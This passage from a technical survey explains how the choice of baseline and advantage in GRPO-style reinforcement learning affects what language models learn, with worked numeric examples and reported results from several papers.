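For theorem proving, *GDEPO* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lets the proof checker alone decide the sign of the advantage. Other rewards, such as one for brevity, change only its size. *DRPO* also keeps the advantage of a long correct answer from becoming negative. Yan and colleagues report an 84 per cent improvement on the hardest of their three benchmarks, but their method also samples again when every proof fails and takes extra steps on hard problems, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the sign rule.

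An output can lose probability even when its advantage is positive. Suppose a policy writes a short proof and a long proof equally often, both correct, and the short one always has an advantage of +1 and the long one +0.2. The average advantage is 0.6, so by the logit identity the expected change in the long proof's logit is proportional to 0.2 − 0.6, which is negative. The sign rule changes the update when the policy draws the long proof, but updates from drawing the short proof can still lower the long proof's probability.

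Pavlenko and colleagues instead split each output into blocks and give each block its own advantage. Correctness determines the advantage of the solution's tokens, and the accuracy of the stated confidence determines the advantage of the confidence report's tokens. They compare confidence reports on correct solutions only with each other, and do the same for reports on wrong solutions. Suppose four correct solutions state a confidence of 0.9, and two wrong ones state 0.3 and 0.5. With a squared-error penalty, the report of 0.3 has an advantage of −0.03 relative to the whole group's mean, although it is the more accurate of the two reports on wrong solutions. Its advantage is +0.08 relative to the mean for wrong solutions.

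With this method and the squared-error penalty, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 75.1 per cent of the problems on the MATH500 benchmark. It solved 72.7 per cent with the whole group's mean as the baseline, and 75.0 per cent with a well-designed combined reward. The logarithmic score also worked when it affected only the confidence block, reaching 76.7 per cent after twice as many steps. But the method requires knowing which tokens control which reward. It would be hard to apply to a length penalty, because every token adds to the length.

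### Penalties that spill over

GRPO penalises every token of a wrong output, including those in correct steps. In an example from *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026), an output correctly computes 5 × 4 = 20, then adds 3 and wrongly gets 24. The update from this output lowers the probability of the correct "20".

Correct outputs that contain the same step strengthen it, but wrong ones can outweigh them. Suppose that two of eight outputs are correct, with advantages of +1.73, and the other six get −0.58 each. If one correct output and four wrong ones begin with the same step, the step's advantages sum to 1.73 − 4 × 0.58, or about −0.58. Only one in five outputs that begin with the step is correct, compared with one in four across the group. GRPO weakens this valid step because the policy tends to make mistakes after it. This follows the objective for the current policy, but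 it can be wasteful if the policy could soon learn to avoid those mistakes.

*TTPO* (2026) describes a method that applies GRPO only to wrong outputs, which removes this counterbalance. To limit the damage, the method penalises only half of each output's tokens, mainly those that had a low probability under the model.

A penalty on a wrong output can also lower the probability of correct outputs that begin differently, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this on three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. They sampled eight outputs for each mathematics question and kept the questions that had both correct and wrong outputs. For each question, they restarted from the same model, took a single GRPO step, and measured the change in the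 average log-probability of the correct outputs.

For many questions, the correct outputs gained little probability, and for one model a significant portion of them became less likely. Deng, Ren and colleagues call this *lazy likelihood displacement*. When they set the negative advantages to zero, the gains were often several times larger, which suggests that the negative advantages were the cause.

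The smallest gains occurred when the wrong outputs were nearly right. For example, one wrong output to a question about how many odd numbers less than 30 are prime followed the right method but left out 29, giving 8 instead of 9. The penalties that most weakened the correct outputs fell on words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection". According to the study's theory, this effect comes from tokens where the model's internal state and prediction errors resemble those in the correct outputs.

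The algebra of a group's update shows how correct outputs can fall. The update moves the model along g₊ − g₋, the average ∇log π of the group's correct outputs minus that of its wrong ones. For a small step, the average log-probabilities change in proportion to

correct outputs: |g₊|² − g₊·g₋
wrong outputs: g₊·g₋ − |g₋|².

If g₊ has length 1, g₋ has length 2 and their dot product is 1.6, the correct outputs change by −0.6 and the wrong ones by −2.4. Both lose probability to outputs the policy didn't sample. The gap between them always widens, here by 1.8, so the correct outputs can fall only if the wrong ones fall further.

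If g₊ and g₋ were averaged over all possible outputs instead of one group, they would point in exactly opposite directions, because ∇log π averages to zero. Their dot product would then be negative, and the correct outputs would become more likely on average. The spillover within a single prompt is therefore an effect of small groups. Updates for other prompts can still make the correct outputs less likely.

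Removing all penalties in a full training run reduced the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 41.1 to 39.8 per cent. Deng, Ren and colleagues instead weakened the penalty only on the tokens that most hurt correct outputs, which raised average scores by 0.8 to 2.4 points over GRPO across five runs. The largest gain, for a 3-billion-parameter model, came almost entirely from five more correct answers on a test of 40 questions.

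### Spillover in search agents

A follow-up paper, *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025), studied models that search for documents before they answer. In one training run, the log-probability of correct outputs fell slowly between about steps 60 and 120, then sharply as the run approached collapse. In repeated single-update tests from this last phase, it fell for more than half the questions. By step 140, about 60 per cent of the wrong outputs began with a search that found the same documents as a correct output, so GRPO was penalising many useful searches.

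A falling log-probability is not always a problem. The average reward was still rising between steps 60 and 120, so the policy was probably spreading its probability over more correct outputs, which made each one less likely.

Deng, Li and colleagues added a penalty for lowering the probability of any output whose advantage was zero or positive. All four of their models collapsed within 300 steps under plain GRPO, but none did with the penalty. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score on seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 0.396, the best published result before collapse, to 0.483. This is good evidence that limiting these falls in probability stabilises training, but weaker evidence that spillover caused the collapse, because the penalty also restrains the policy more generally.

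### Losing the rarer correct solutions

Expected reward depends on how often the policy is correct, not on how many different correct solutions it can write. Suppose a policy writes one correct solution 50 per cent of the time, a second correct one 1 per cent of the time, and each of 49 wrong outputs 1 per cent of the time. Both correct solutions have the same advantage, but the ordinary gradient favours the more common one. With a learning rate of 1 and an independent logit for each output, one exact step changes the probabilities as follows:

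| Output | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct solution | +0.245 | 50% | 56.2% |
| Rare correct solution | +0.0049 | 1% | 0.88% |
| All wrong outputs together | −0.0051 each | 49% | 42.9% |

The success rate rises from 51 to about 57 per cent while the rare solution becomes less likely. The objective doesn't require this drop, because the correct outputs could have gained probability from the wrong outputs alone. The drop doesn't matter to someone who wants one answer and gets a correct one. It is a problem if users sample many answers, or if the rare method would also have solved harder problems.

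Small groups make the problem worse because they seldom include a rare solution. In *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that GRPO leaves the logit of an unsampled output unchanged, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. But the output's probability can still fall if the logits of more likely outputs rise.

Yu and colleagues then measured how many problems a 7-billion-parameter model could solve in up to 256 attempts. GRPO improved its success rate on a single attempt, but with 256 attempts the trained model solved fewer problems than the original on two of three benchmarks. Dividing all positive advantages by ten gave better results than GRPO on all three, and the lead grew with the number of attempts. With this change, the group's advantages sum to a negative number, which raises the logits of unsampled outputs in proportion to their probabilities.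 These include wrong outputs in which the model is confident, and late in training the number of problems with no correct output suddenly rose.

*F-GRPO* (2026), which modifies GRPO to keep the model from forgetting rare solutions, shows a similar trade-off. F-GRPO scored higher than GRPO on four of nine benchmarks with one attempt, and on eight with 64 attempts. On AIME 2024, for example, it scored 35.8 per cent with 64 attempts, compared with 32.0 per cent for GRPO.

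GRPO's baseline can cancel a direct reward for variety. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) analyses a bonus that grows with an answer's quality and its distance from the others. In a group of two, equally good answers get the same bonus, so both have zero advantage however different they are. If one is slightly better, a larger bonus widens the gap between their rewards, especially in the most diverse pairs, and so weakens the other answer more. With groups of eight and a bonus that compares pairs of outputs, GRPO keeps three sevenths of the effect the bonus should have.

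Zhou, Liu and Chen (2026), in *One Offset, Two Directions*, changed the baseline for subgroups of outputs without changing the reward. For each prompt, they chose four solution strategies written by the model and sampled eight outputs with each. They then offset each strategy's baseline by 0.3 times the difference between its mean reward and the group's. Suppose the group mean is 0.4 and one strategy succeeds once in eight attempts. Before division by σ, that success normally gets an advantage of +0.60. Adding the negative offset to the baseline raises the advantage to +0.68, and subtracting it lowers the advantage to +0.52.

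Averaged over the four mathematics competitions they used, the success rates in per cent were:

| Method | Qwen3-8B, 1 attempt | Qwen3-8B, 16 attempts | Olmo3-7B, 1 attempt | Olmo3-7B, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 23.5 | 52.0 | 31.2 | 57.5 |
| Strategies, no offset | 22.3 | 50.0 | 29.0 | 55.3 |
| Offset added to baseline | 22.9 | 51.2 | 28.8 | 56.7 |
| Offset subtracted from baseline | 23.3 | 53.7 | 29.2 | 57.9 |

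Subtracting the offset worked better than adding it, although one might expect extra credit for successes with weak strategies to preserve more variety. With 16 attempts, both adding and subtracting it improved results over the same sampling without an offset. This may be because the offset is nearly an ordinary baseline if the strategy stays in the prompt during the update, so it can't change the policy much on average in either direction. Compared with plain GRPO, the better version gained only 1.7 and 0.4 points with 16 attempts, and it lost 0.2 and 2.0 points with one attempt.

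## When does the choice of baseline change what the model learns?

A baseline that doesn't depend on the output leaves the expected update unchanged, but it can still change the policy that training ends with, because each sampled update affects which outputs the policy is likely to draw next. Suppose the policy draws a mediocre output early in training. If the baseline is below that output's reward, the update makes the output more likely, so the policy tends to draw it again and reinforce it further. A baseline above the reward makes the output less likely, and the policy is then more likely to draw something else.

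*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) works out when the baseline changes what is learned in bandits, problems with a few possible outputs and no prompt. It mostly uses the natural gradient, which removes the factor of π that slows learning about rare outputs under the ordinary gradient. Each update changes only the logit of the output drawn, by α(r − b)/π, where α is the learning rate, r is the reward, b is the baseline and π is the probability of that output.

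In their simplest case, two outputs have rewards of 1 and 0. Let p be the probability of the better one and θ the difference between the two logits. Drawing the better output changes θ by α(1 − b)/p, and drawing the worse one changes it by αb/(1 − p). Weighted by their chances, these changes average α for every b. With p = 0.5 and α = 0.5, three baselines give:

| Baseline | Change in θ, better output drawn | Change in θ, worse output drawn | Average | New p, better output drawn | New p, worse output drawn |
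|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +2.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 2 | −1.0 | +2.0 | +0.5 | 0.27 | 0.88 |

Baselines of −1 and 2 produce updates with the same average and variance here, but a baseline of −1 makes whichever output the policy samples more likely, while a baseline of 2 makes it less likely. Using a baseline of −1 is equivalent to adding 1 to both rewards, so a developer who scores the outputs 2 and 1 and uses no baseline gets the results in the first row of the table.

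With a baseline of −1, one draw of the worse output lowers p to 0.27, a second lowers it to 0.16 and a third to 0.09. The probability falls so fast that the policy has about a 24 per cent chance of never drawing the better output. Chung and colleagues proved that any fixed negative baseline carries some chance of this permanent lock-in. They also ran 100 simulations of 200 steps at each of three learning rates with a baseline of −1. The policy converged to the worse output in 5, 14 and 22 per cent of the runs, from the lowest learning rate to the highest.

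A high baseline prevents early lock-in, but it can also keep the policy from settling. With a baseline of 2, when a policy nearly always writes the better output, nearly every update lowers that output's probability. The least noisy baseline in this problem is 1 − p. Chung and colleagues proved that the policy converges to the better output if the baseline stays a fixed distance of less than 1 from that value. If the baseline is more than 1 below it, the policy can converge to the worse output. If the baseline is 1 or more above it, they proved only that the policy will at some point come arbitrarily close to always writing the better output, and did not prove that it stays there.

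### When the least noisy baseline is the risky one

With three outputs, even the baseline that minimises noise can cause lock-in. Chung and colleagues proved this for rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. Suppose the policy currently writes the middle output 98 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent. The least noisy baseline is then about 0.50, and the expected reward is 0.696. These are the advantages with each of them, and with a higher baseline of 0.85:

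| Baseline | Best output | Middle output | Worst output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, least noise | +0.50 | +0.20 | −0.50 |
| 0.696, expected reward | +0.304 | +0.004 | −0.696 |
| 0.85, between the top two rewards | +0.15 | −0.15 | −0.85 |

With a baseline of 0.50, each draw of the output with the middle reward raises its logit by about a fifth of the learning rate. If the policy draws only that output for a while, the probability of the other two falls exponentially, and the policy has a positive chance of never drawing them again.

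A baseline between the top two rewards, 0.7 and 1, raises the probability of the best output whichever output the policy draws. Chung and colleagues proved that such a baseline leads the policy to the best output with probability 1, even though its updates are noisier. A developer would normally need to know the top two rewards in advance to choose such a baseline. CoRPO's correctness threshold is a rough substitute because it is higher than the reward of every failed output.

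In this example, the expected reward also gives the middle output a positive advantage, but a tiny one. Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* that this is enough to prevent permanent lock-in. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, an output's advantage over the expected reward is at most 1 − π, where π is its probability. As that probability rises, each further draw therefore strengthens the output less. After t draws of the same output in a row, the total probability of the others is still at least of the order of 1/t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, so the policy is certain to draw something else eventually. Without a baseline, and with positive rewards, the remaining probability shrinks exponentially, so its sum over draws is finite and the policy may never draw anything else.

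Mei and colleagues also showed that the variance of the natural-gradient update grows without limit as the policy becomes deterministic, with or without this baseline. Lower variance therefore can't explain the baseline's benefit, which they attribute to less aggressive updates.

Even with this guarantee, the policy can take a very long time to reach the best option. In one of the paper's simulations, the best of 20 options had an average reward of 0.97, the second best had 0.95, and the policy initially chose the second best 88 per cent of the time. Because the rewards were also very noisy, the policy took about 8 million updates to move to the best option. The proof also uses the exact expected reward as the baseline, which nobody has when training a language model. GRPO's group mean limits lock-in more crudely, since a group whose outputs all score the same produces no update.

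These problems are worse with the natural gradient than with the ordinary gradient. Chung and colleagues proved that, with the ordinary gradient, the policy with two outputs converges to the better one. In practice, however, with a negative baseline it could still stay near the worse one for a long time.

They also tested the natural gradient on a task with several steps. An agent had to cross a grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.6 and 0.3 nearby and one worth 1 in the farthest room. With a baseline 1 below the value that minimizes noise, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal. Agents with higher baselines earned more, but they did not fully converge to the best route.

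### Data from an older policy

So far, every output has come from the policy in training. Developers often relax this condition to save time, as PPO does when it takes several steps on one batch. Write μ for the policy that wrote the data and π for the current one. A baseline b then contributes

−b Σ μ(y) ∇log π(y)

to the expected update. If μ equals π, the sum is zero, as in the original proof. If not, it is generally not zero, and it points in the direction that makes the data more likely under the current policy. Supervised training on the same data would move the model in that direction too. Lowering the baseline by δ therefore adds imitation of the older policy with a weight of δ, and raising the baseline removes imitation. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) both interpret a lowered baseline this way.

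An exact correction is to multiply each output's update by π(y)/μ(y), which makes the sum an average over π again, so it vanishes. But for a long output, this ratio is a product of thousands of token ratios and varies greatly. PPO and GRPO instead use a separate, clipped ratio for each token, so they correct the update only approximately.

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, left out the correction and studied what the baseline does on its own. If each output has an independent logit, the expected change in the logit of output a is proportional to

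μ(a)(r(a) − b) − π(a)(M − b),

where M is the mean reward of the data. At the start, when π equals μ, this reduces to μ(a)(r(a) − M) and the baseline cancels. The first step is therefore the same for every baseline, and differences build up only as the policy moves away from the data.

If b is below M, the second term pushes down the logits of likely outputs. An output's logit stops rising once its probability is high enough, and the policy can converge to a mixture of outputs. If b equals M, the second term is zero, and the output with the largest μ(a)(r(a) − M) eventually takes all the probability (barring ties). If b is above M, the second term changes sign and pushes up the logits of outputs that are already likely, so the final policy can depend on the initial policy.

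For example, suppose the data contain a best output 10 per cent of the time, a mediocre one 50 per cent and a bad one 40 per cent, with rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0. Their mean reward is 0.4. The formula of Arnal and colleagues for the final policy gives:

| Baseline | Best output | Mediocre output | Bad output | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data, before training | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.40 |
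| −1 | 14% | 57% | 29% | 0.49 |
| 0 | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0.64 |
| 0.4, the mean | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.60 |

When the baseline is the mean reward, the policy stops producing the best output entirely, because the mediocre output is five times as common in the data. A higher baseline can be even worse. With a baseline of 1, a policy that starts out producing the bad output almost every time continues to do so.

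Developers usually replace the data from time to time with outputs from the updated policy. Arnal and colleagues proved that if the baseline is below the mean of the initial data, the expected reward doesn't fall from one round to the next, and reaches the maximum only if the baseline is low enough. A baseline just below the mean may not be low enough. In the example, any baseline between one third and 0.4 removes the best output in the first round, and later data can't bring it back. A very low baseline keeps that output but makes progress slow, judging by the row for −1.

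A low baseline keeps the policy broad here but made it narrow in the bandit results, because the data here are fixed, whereas the bandit policies trained on their own outputs. When a policy trains on its own outputs, strengthening an output makes the policy draw it more often, and this feedback causes lock-in. With fixed data, strengthening an output doesn't change how often it appears in training.

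Arnal and colleagues report that a conservatively low baseline also worked better on off-policy data in experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports more mixed results from comparing a lowered baseline with GRPO. The lowered baseline averaged 48.4 per cent over seven mathematics benchmarks, against 46.4 for GRPO. It was ahead by 9.0 points on MATH500 and 5.4 on the school problems of GSM8K, but behind on all three sets of competition problems from AMC and AIME, by 4.5, 1.1 and 4.3 points. The method as Arnal and colleagues define it also omits GRPO's probability ratios, so the baseline may not account for the whole difference.

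*ASymPO* (2026) describes a related problem in asynchronous training, where the model is updated while other machines generate outputs with older versions of it. The advantages in a group sum to zero, but the contributions of good and bad outputs to the training loss need not balance once the current policy gives them very different probabilities. The softmax derivative suggests why this matters. An update changes a token's logit in proportion to one minus the token's probability, so the factor is 0.1 when raising a token with a probability of 0.9 and 0.95 when lowering one with a probability of 0.05. The current policy seldom samples such low-probability tokens, but data from older versions can keep penalising them.

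### Training on only correct or only wrong outputs

Pass/fail rewards allow a simple test of extreme baselines. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight outputs per problem in each batch. Correct outputs had a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1. One version trained only on the correct outputs, which is equivalent to using a baseline of −1, apart from a factor of two in the size of the update. Another trained only on the wrong outputs, which is equivalent to a baseline of +1 with the same factor of two.

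The two versions that Zhu and colleagues present as different objectives have identical exact gradients. The first maximises the total probability of correct outputs, p, and the second minimises the total probability of wrong ones, 1 − p, so the objectives differ only by a constant. Any difference between the trained models must come from sampling, the size and number of steps, clipping, the optimiser or stale data.

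The figures for Qwen2.5-Math-7B are the percentages of problems solved within 1 or 256 attempts:

| Training | MATH, 1 | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 | AIME 2025, 256 | AMC23, 1 | AMC23, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Correct outputs only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong outputs only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
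| Both, correct weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

With one attempt per problem, the trained models score within 2.5 points of each other on every benchmark. With 256 attempts, the model trained only on correct outputs scores 5.7 to 10 points lower than the one trained only on wrong outputs. The gaps on the two competitions are only about three problems each, so the MATH result is the strongest evidence that training only on correct outputs made the model's answers less varied.

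Measurements during training also fit the account of lock-in. The policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability, fell quickly when it trained on correct outputs and stayed close to its original level when it trained on wrong ones. Entropy under GRPO and PPO was in between. Zhu and colleagues explain that penalising a token moves its probability to the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities. Penalising wrong outputs should therefore work best when the model already favours good alternatives, but they tested only Qwen models, which are strong at mathematics.

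Penalties alone worked at first, but Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline noticeably after hundreds of steps. Keeping the correct outputs at one tenth of their usual weight avoided the decline.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, ran a similar test with rewards of 1 and 0. They replaced GRPO's group mean with a constant of 0, so that only correct outputs produced updates, or with a constant of 1, so that only wrong ones did. They trained on either 8 or 1,024 science questions and removed GRPO's division by length. At both sizes, the two constants gave about the same single-attempt success rate as standard GRPO.

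This agrees with most of what Zhu and colleagues found for success on a single attempt. The two teams' conclusions differ mainly because Zhu and colleagues also measured success over many attempts, where a loss of variety shows up. A constant baseline of 0 could have made Rahman and colleagues' policies less varied without affecting their comparison.

The measure doesn't explain everything. With Qwen3-4B, training on correct outputs alone failed to improve even the single-attempt score, while training on wrong outputs alone reached 94.0 per cent on MATH and GRPO reached 93.9. Differences in training may have contributed to the disagreement between the studies. Zhu and colleagues divided each batch into smaller ones and took several gradient steps, so the later steps used outputs from a slightly older version of the model and clipping could take effect. Rahman and colleagues trained strictly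 on-policy, and they suggest clipping as a possible reason for the disagreement. They also kept only questions that the model had solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. This excluded the hardest questions, on which a constant baseline of 0 would have given the model almost nothing to learn from.

Neither experiment shows what a constant baseline does to graded rewards. Zhu and colleagues note that their split into positive and negative outputs relies on pass/fail rewards, because subtracting the batch mean never reverses the sign of such rewards.

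### Small batches, large steps and old data

When a policy trains on its own outputs, the baseline matters less as each update averages more draws. In the example with two outputs and a baseline of −1, a single draw moves the policy the wrong way half the time. An average of eight draws does so 14 per cent of the time, and an average of 64 about 0.4 per cent. Smaller steps help for the same reason. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps leaves the average movement about the same but reduces the random part by roughly 30 per cent.

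A large batch can contain few outputs per prompt. Zhu and colleagues used 1,024 problems per batch but only eight outputs for each, and the choice between correct and wrong outputs still clearly affected variety.

With AdamW, noise can also slow learning, because AdamW divides each step by the gradient's typical size, which noise increases. In the example with two outputs, a baseline of −1 or 2 gives changes of +2 and −1, which average 0.5 but have a typical size (root mean square) of 1.58. With a baseline of 0.5, the average and the typical size are both 0.5. If the policy stayed at p = 0.5, AdamW would therefore move it about three times as far per step, on average, with a baseline of 0.5 as with −1 or 2.

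When the data come from an older policy, the baseline changes the expected update itself, so a larger batch only gives a more precise estimate of the altered update. Even standard GRPO has some of this problem if it takes several steps on the same group. Clipping doesn't fully limit how far the policy drifts from its data, because AdamW's momentum can carry the policy past the clipping limit after the gradient from the advantages has vanished, as Fontana and colleagues proved. Smaller steps help here too, because they keep the policy closer to its data until the next batch arrives.

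## Which errors in a reward cancel out, and which are amplified?

Subtracting a baseline removes any error that affects all outputs to a prompt equally, but not an error that differs from one output to the next. To see this, write the reward of output i as

r_i = q_i + c + e_i,

where q_i is the output's true quality, c is an error shared by all outputs to the prompt, and e_i is an error specific to that output. Subtracting the group mean gives

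r_i − r̄ = (q_i − q̄) + (e_i − ē).

The shared error c cancels out. A critic that has learned to predict the same rewards also removes it, because its predictions include c. Subtracting the average of a batch with different prompts doesn't fully remove c, because c can differ between prompts, but the remainder only adds noise to the update.

The effect of the specific error e_i depends on whether it is random. If a judge scores the same output slightly differently each time and the errors average to zero, they add noise but don't change the expected update, as long as the program only subtracts the mean. If the judge always overrates a confident tone, the error affects the update just as real quality would, so training makes the policy sound more confident.

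Dividing by the group's standard deviation σ can greatly enlarge specific errors. In the table below, both groups have the same shared error of +0.2 and the same specific errors of −0.03, +0.01, −0.01 and +0.03.

| Group | True quality | Reward | Reward − mean | Divided by σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different quality | 0.90 | 1.07 | +0.37 | +1.36 |
| | 0.60 | 0.81 | +0.11 | +0.40 |
| | 0.40 | 0.59 | −0.11 | −0.40 |
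| | 0.10 | 0.33 | −0.37 | −1.36 |
| Similar quality | 0.51 | 0.68 | −0.02 | −1.26 |
| | 0.50 | 0.71 | +0.01 | +0.63 |
| | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.01 | −0.63 |
| | 0.49 | 0.72 | +0.02 | +1.26 |

The reward errors barely matter in the group whose outputs differ in quality. In the group whose outputs are similar, they make the best output look like the worst. If the program only subtracts the mean, this mistake has little effect, because the advantages in that group are at most 0.02 in size, compared with 0.37 in the first group. If the program also divides by each group's standard deviation σ, the group with the wrong ranking has almost as much influence on training as the first group.

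Dividing by σ can also turn random errors into systematic ones. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) analyses models that predict the probability of an uncertain event and shows that this division biases GRPO's advantages. Suppose an event happens 70 per cent of the time, and a group contains the predictions 0.70 and 0.95. With a squared-error penalty, 0.70 scores better on average (−0.21 against −0.27), but 0.95 scores better whenever the event happens. In a group of two, the division gives the better-scoring prediction an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however large the gap between their scores. The overconfident prediction therefore gets an average advantage of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. Without the division, its average advantage is −0.03, because it scores much worse than 0.70 when the event doesn't happen and only slightly better when it does.

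### Reward models trained on comparisons

Developers usually fit a reward model to human comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model. For two outputs A and B to the same prompt, it gives the probability that people prefer A as

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices likely, and the formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt and subtracting 3 from every score for another changes neither the predictions nor the loss. The data therefore don't determine c, the constant added to every score for a given prompt. A score of 8 from such a model doesn't mean that an output is good, and an 8 on one prompt needn't be better than a 2 on another. A baseline for each prompt removes this arbitrary constant.

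Developers can choose a reward model's zero point. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a model trained with PPO on human preferences. OpenAI shifted the reward model's scores so that answers written by its human labellers averaged zero. This adds the same constant to every score, so the levels of individual prompts remain undetermined.

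In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two outputs' scores predicts how often people will prefer the higher-scoring one. If the difference is 1, the model predicts they will prefer it 73 per cent of the time. Niu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Absolute to Relative* that these differences are unstable, because the loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and the rejected output grows. That is true if the same output wins every comparison. If people disagree, the loss is lowest at a finite gap, so the scores need not grow without limit.

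One extreme score can change the sign of another output's advantage, even when the ranking of the outputs stays the same. Suppose four outputs score 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting the mean of 2.5 and dividing by the standard deviation gives the third output an advantage of +0.45. If the reward model gives the last output 20 instead of 4, the mean rises to 6.5 and the third output's advantage becomes −0.45.

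### Replacing scores with ranks

Niu and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR), uses each output's rank in its group instead of its score. Without a checker, the best output gets a reward of 1, the worst gets 0, and the others are evenly spaced between them. With a checker, each output keeps its 0 or 1 for correctness and gets a bonus of up to 0.1 for its rank. The ranks can come from an ordinary reward model's scores or from a ranking model that Niu and colleagues trained to read four outputs together.

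In the example with the extreme score, ranking restores the third output's advantage to +0.45. But ranking, like dividing by σ, treats a trivial lead the same as a large one. Ranking the four outputs of similar quality in the first table would still put the worst one first.

In the writing experiments, Niu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with each of two reward models, using either the reward model's scores or the ranks derived from them. Switching from scores to ranks raised the WritingBench result from 72.9 to 73.6 with one reward model and from 73.1 to 74.7 with the other. Training with their own ranking model gave 81.3. Most of this larger gain must come from the different reward model or its training data, since ranking alone added at most 1.6 points.

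On reasoning tasks, the version with a checker beat GRPO at both model sizes (average accuracy in per cent):

| Training | 1.5B, mathematics | 1.5B, logic | 8B, mathematics | 8B, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 7.4 | 61.6 | 32.4 |
| GRPO | 53.4 | 12.5 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| RLRR, ranks only | 55.5 | 18.8 | 64.1 | 61.9 |
| RLRR, correctness plus ranks | 55.4 | 24.8 | 65.9 | 64.8 |

Even the version labelled "ranks only" uses the checker, because Niu and colleagues always rank correct outputs above wrong ones. Among correct outputs, they rank shorter ones higher. They also keep a correct output's advantage at or above −0.001 and a wrong output's at or below +0.001.

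An ablation suggests that the quality of the ranking contributed little to the gain over GRPO. Niu and colleagues kept correct outputs above wrong ones but shuffled the order within each set. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 37.5 per cent, compared with 38.0 for the ranking model and 36.3 for GRPO. About 70 per cent of the gain therefore remained when the order within each set was random.

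The limits on advantages may explain much of this. They let training strengthen the top-ranked outputs in an all-correct group, or weaken the bottom-ranked outputs in an all-wrong group, with little opposite effect on the rest. Even a random ranking then moves the policy towards correct outputs in groups that GRPO would ignore. This would also fit the finding that RLRR's lead on mathematics was 1.0 points with groups of eight but vanished with groups of 16, which are less often all correct or all wrong.

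### Accurate scores that are too close together

A reward model can rank every pair of outputs correctly and still train a policy slowly. Suppose a policy produces two outputs equally often. If they score 1 and 0, the gradient on the better output's logit is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. If they score 0.51 and 0.50, the gradient is 0.0025, so learning is 100 times slower at first even though the ranking is the same.

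Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* through the *reward variance*, the variance in scores across the policy's own outputs to a prompt. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of this variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. The result covers ordinary language models but assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

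They also proved, for policies with an independent logit for each output, that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with one that ranks almost every pair of outputs wrongly. The inaccurate model only needs to score one excellent output much higher than all the others. The accurate model can give nearly equal scores to all the outputs the policy is likely to produce, and clearly different scores only to outputs the policy almost never produces. Because the variance of the reward depends on the policy, a reward model that works well for training one language model may train another slowly.

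Razin and colleagues tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They treated an existing reward model as the true measure of quality and trained other reward models to imitate its preferences. They also made a perfectly accurate copy of the true reward with smaller gaps between scores. All the rewards were on the same overall scale.

| Reward used for training | Variance on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on other models' outputs |
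|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on other models' outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The accurate reward with smaller gaps raised true quality significantly more slowly than less accurate rewards. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imitations raised true quality more than training on the true reward did. Across the six reward models compared, not counting the true reward, the gain in true quality after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with the reward's variance and −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's outputs. Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, where training on an imitation stopped improving true quality sooner and could eventually reduce it.

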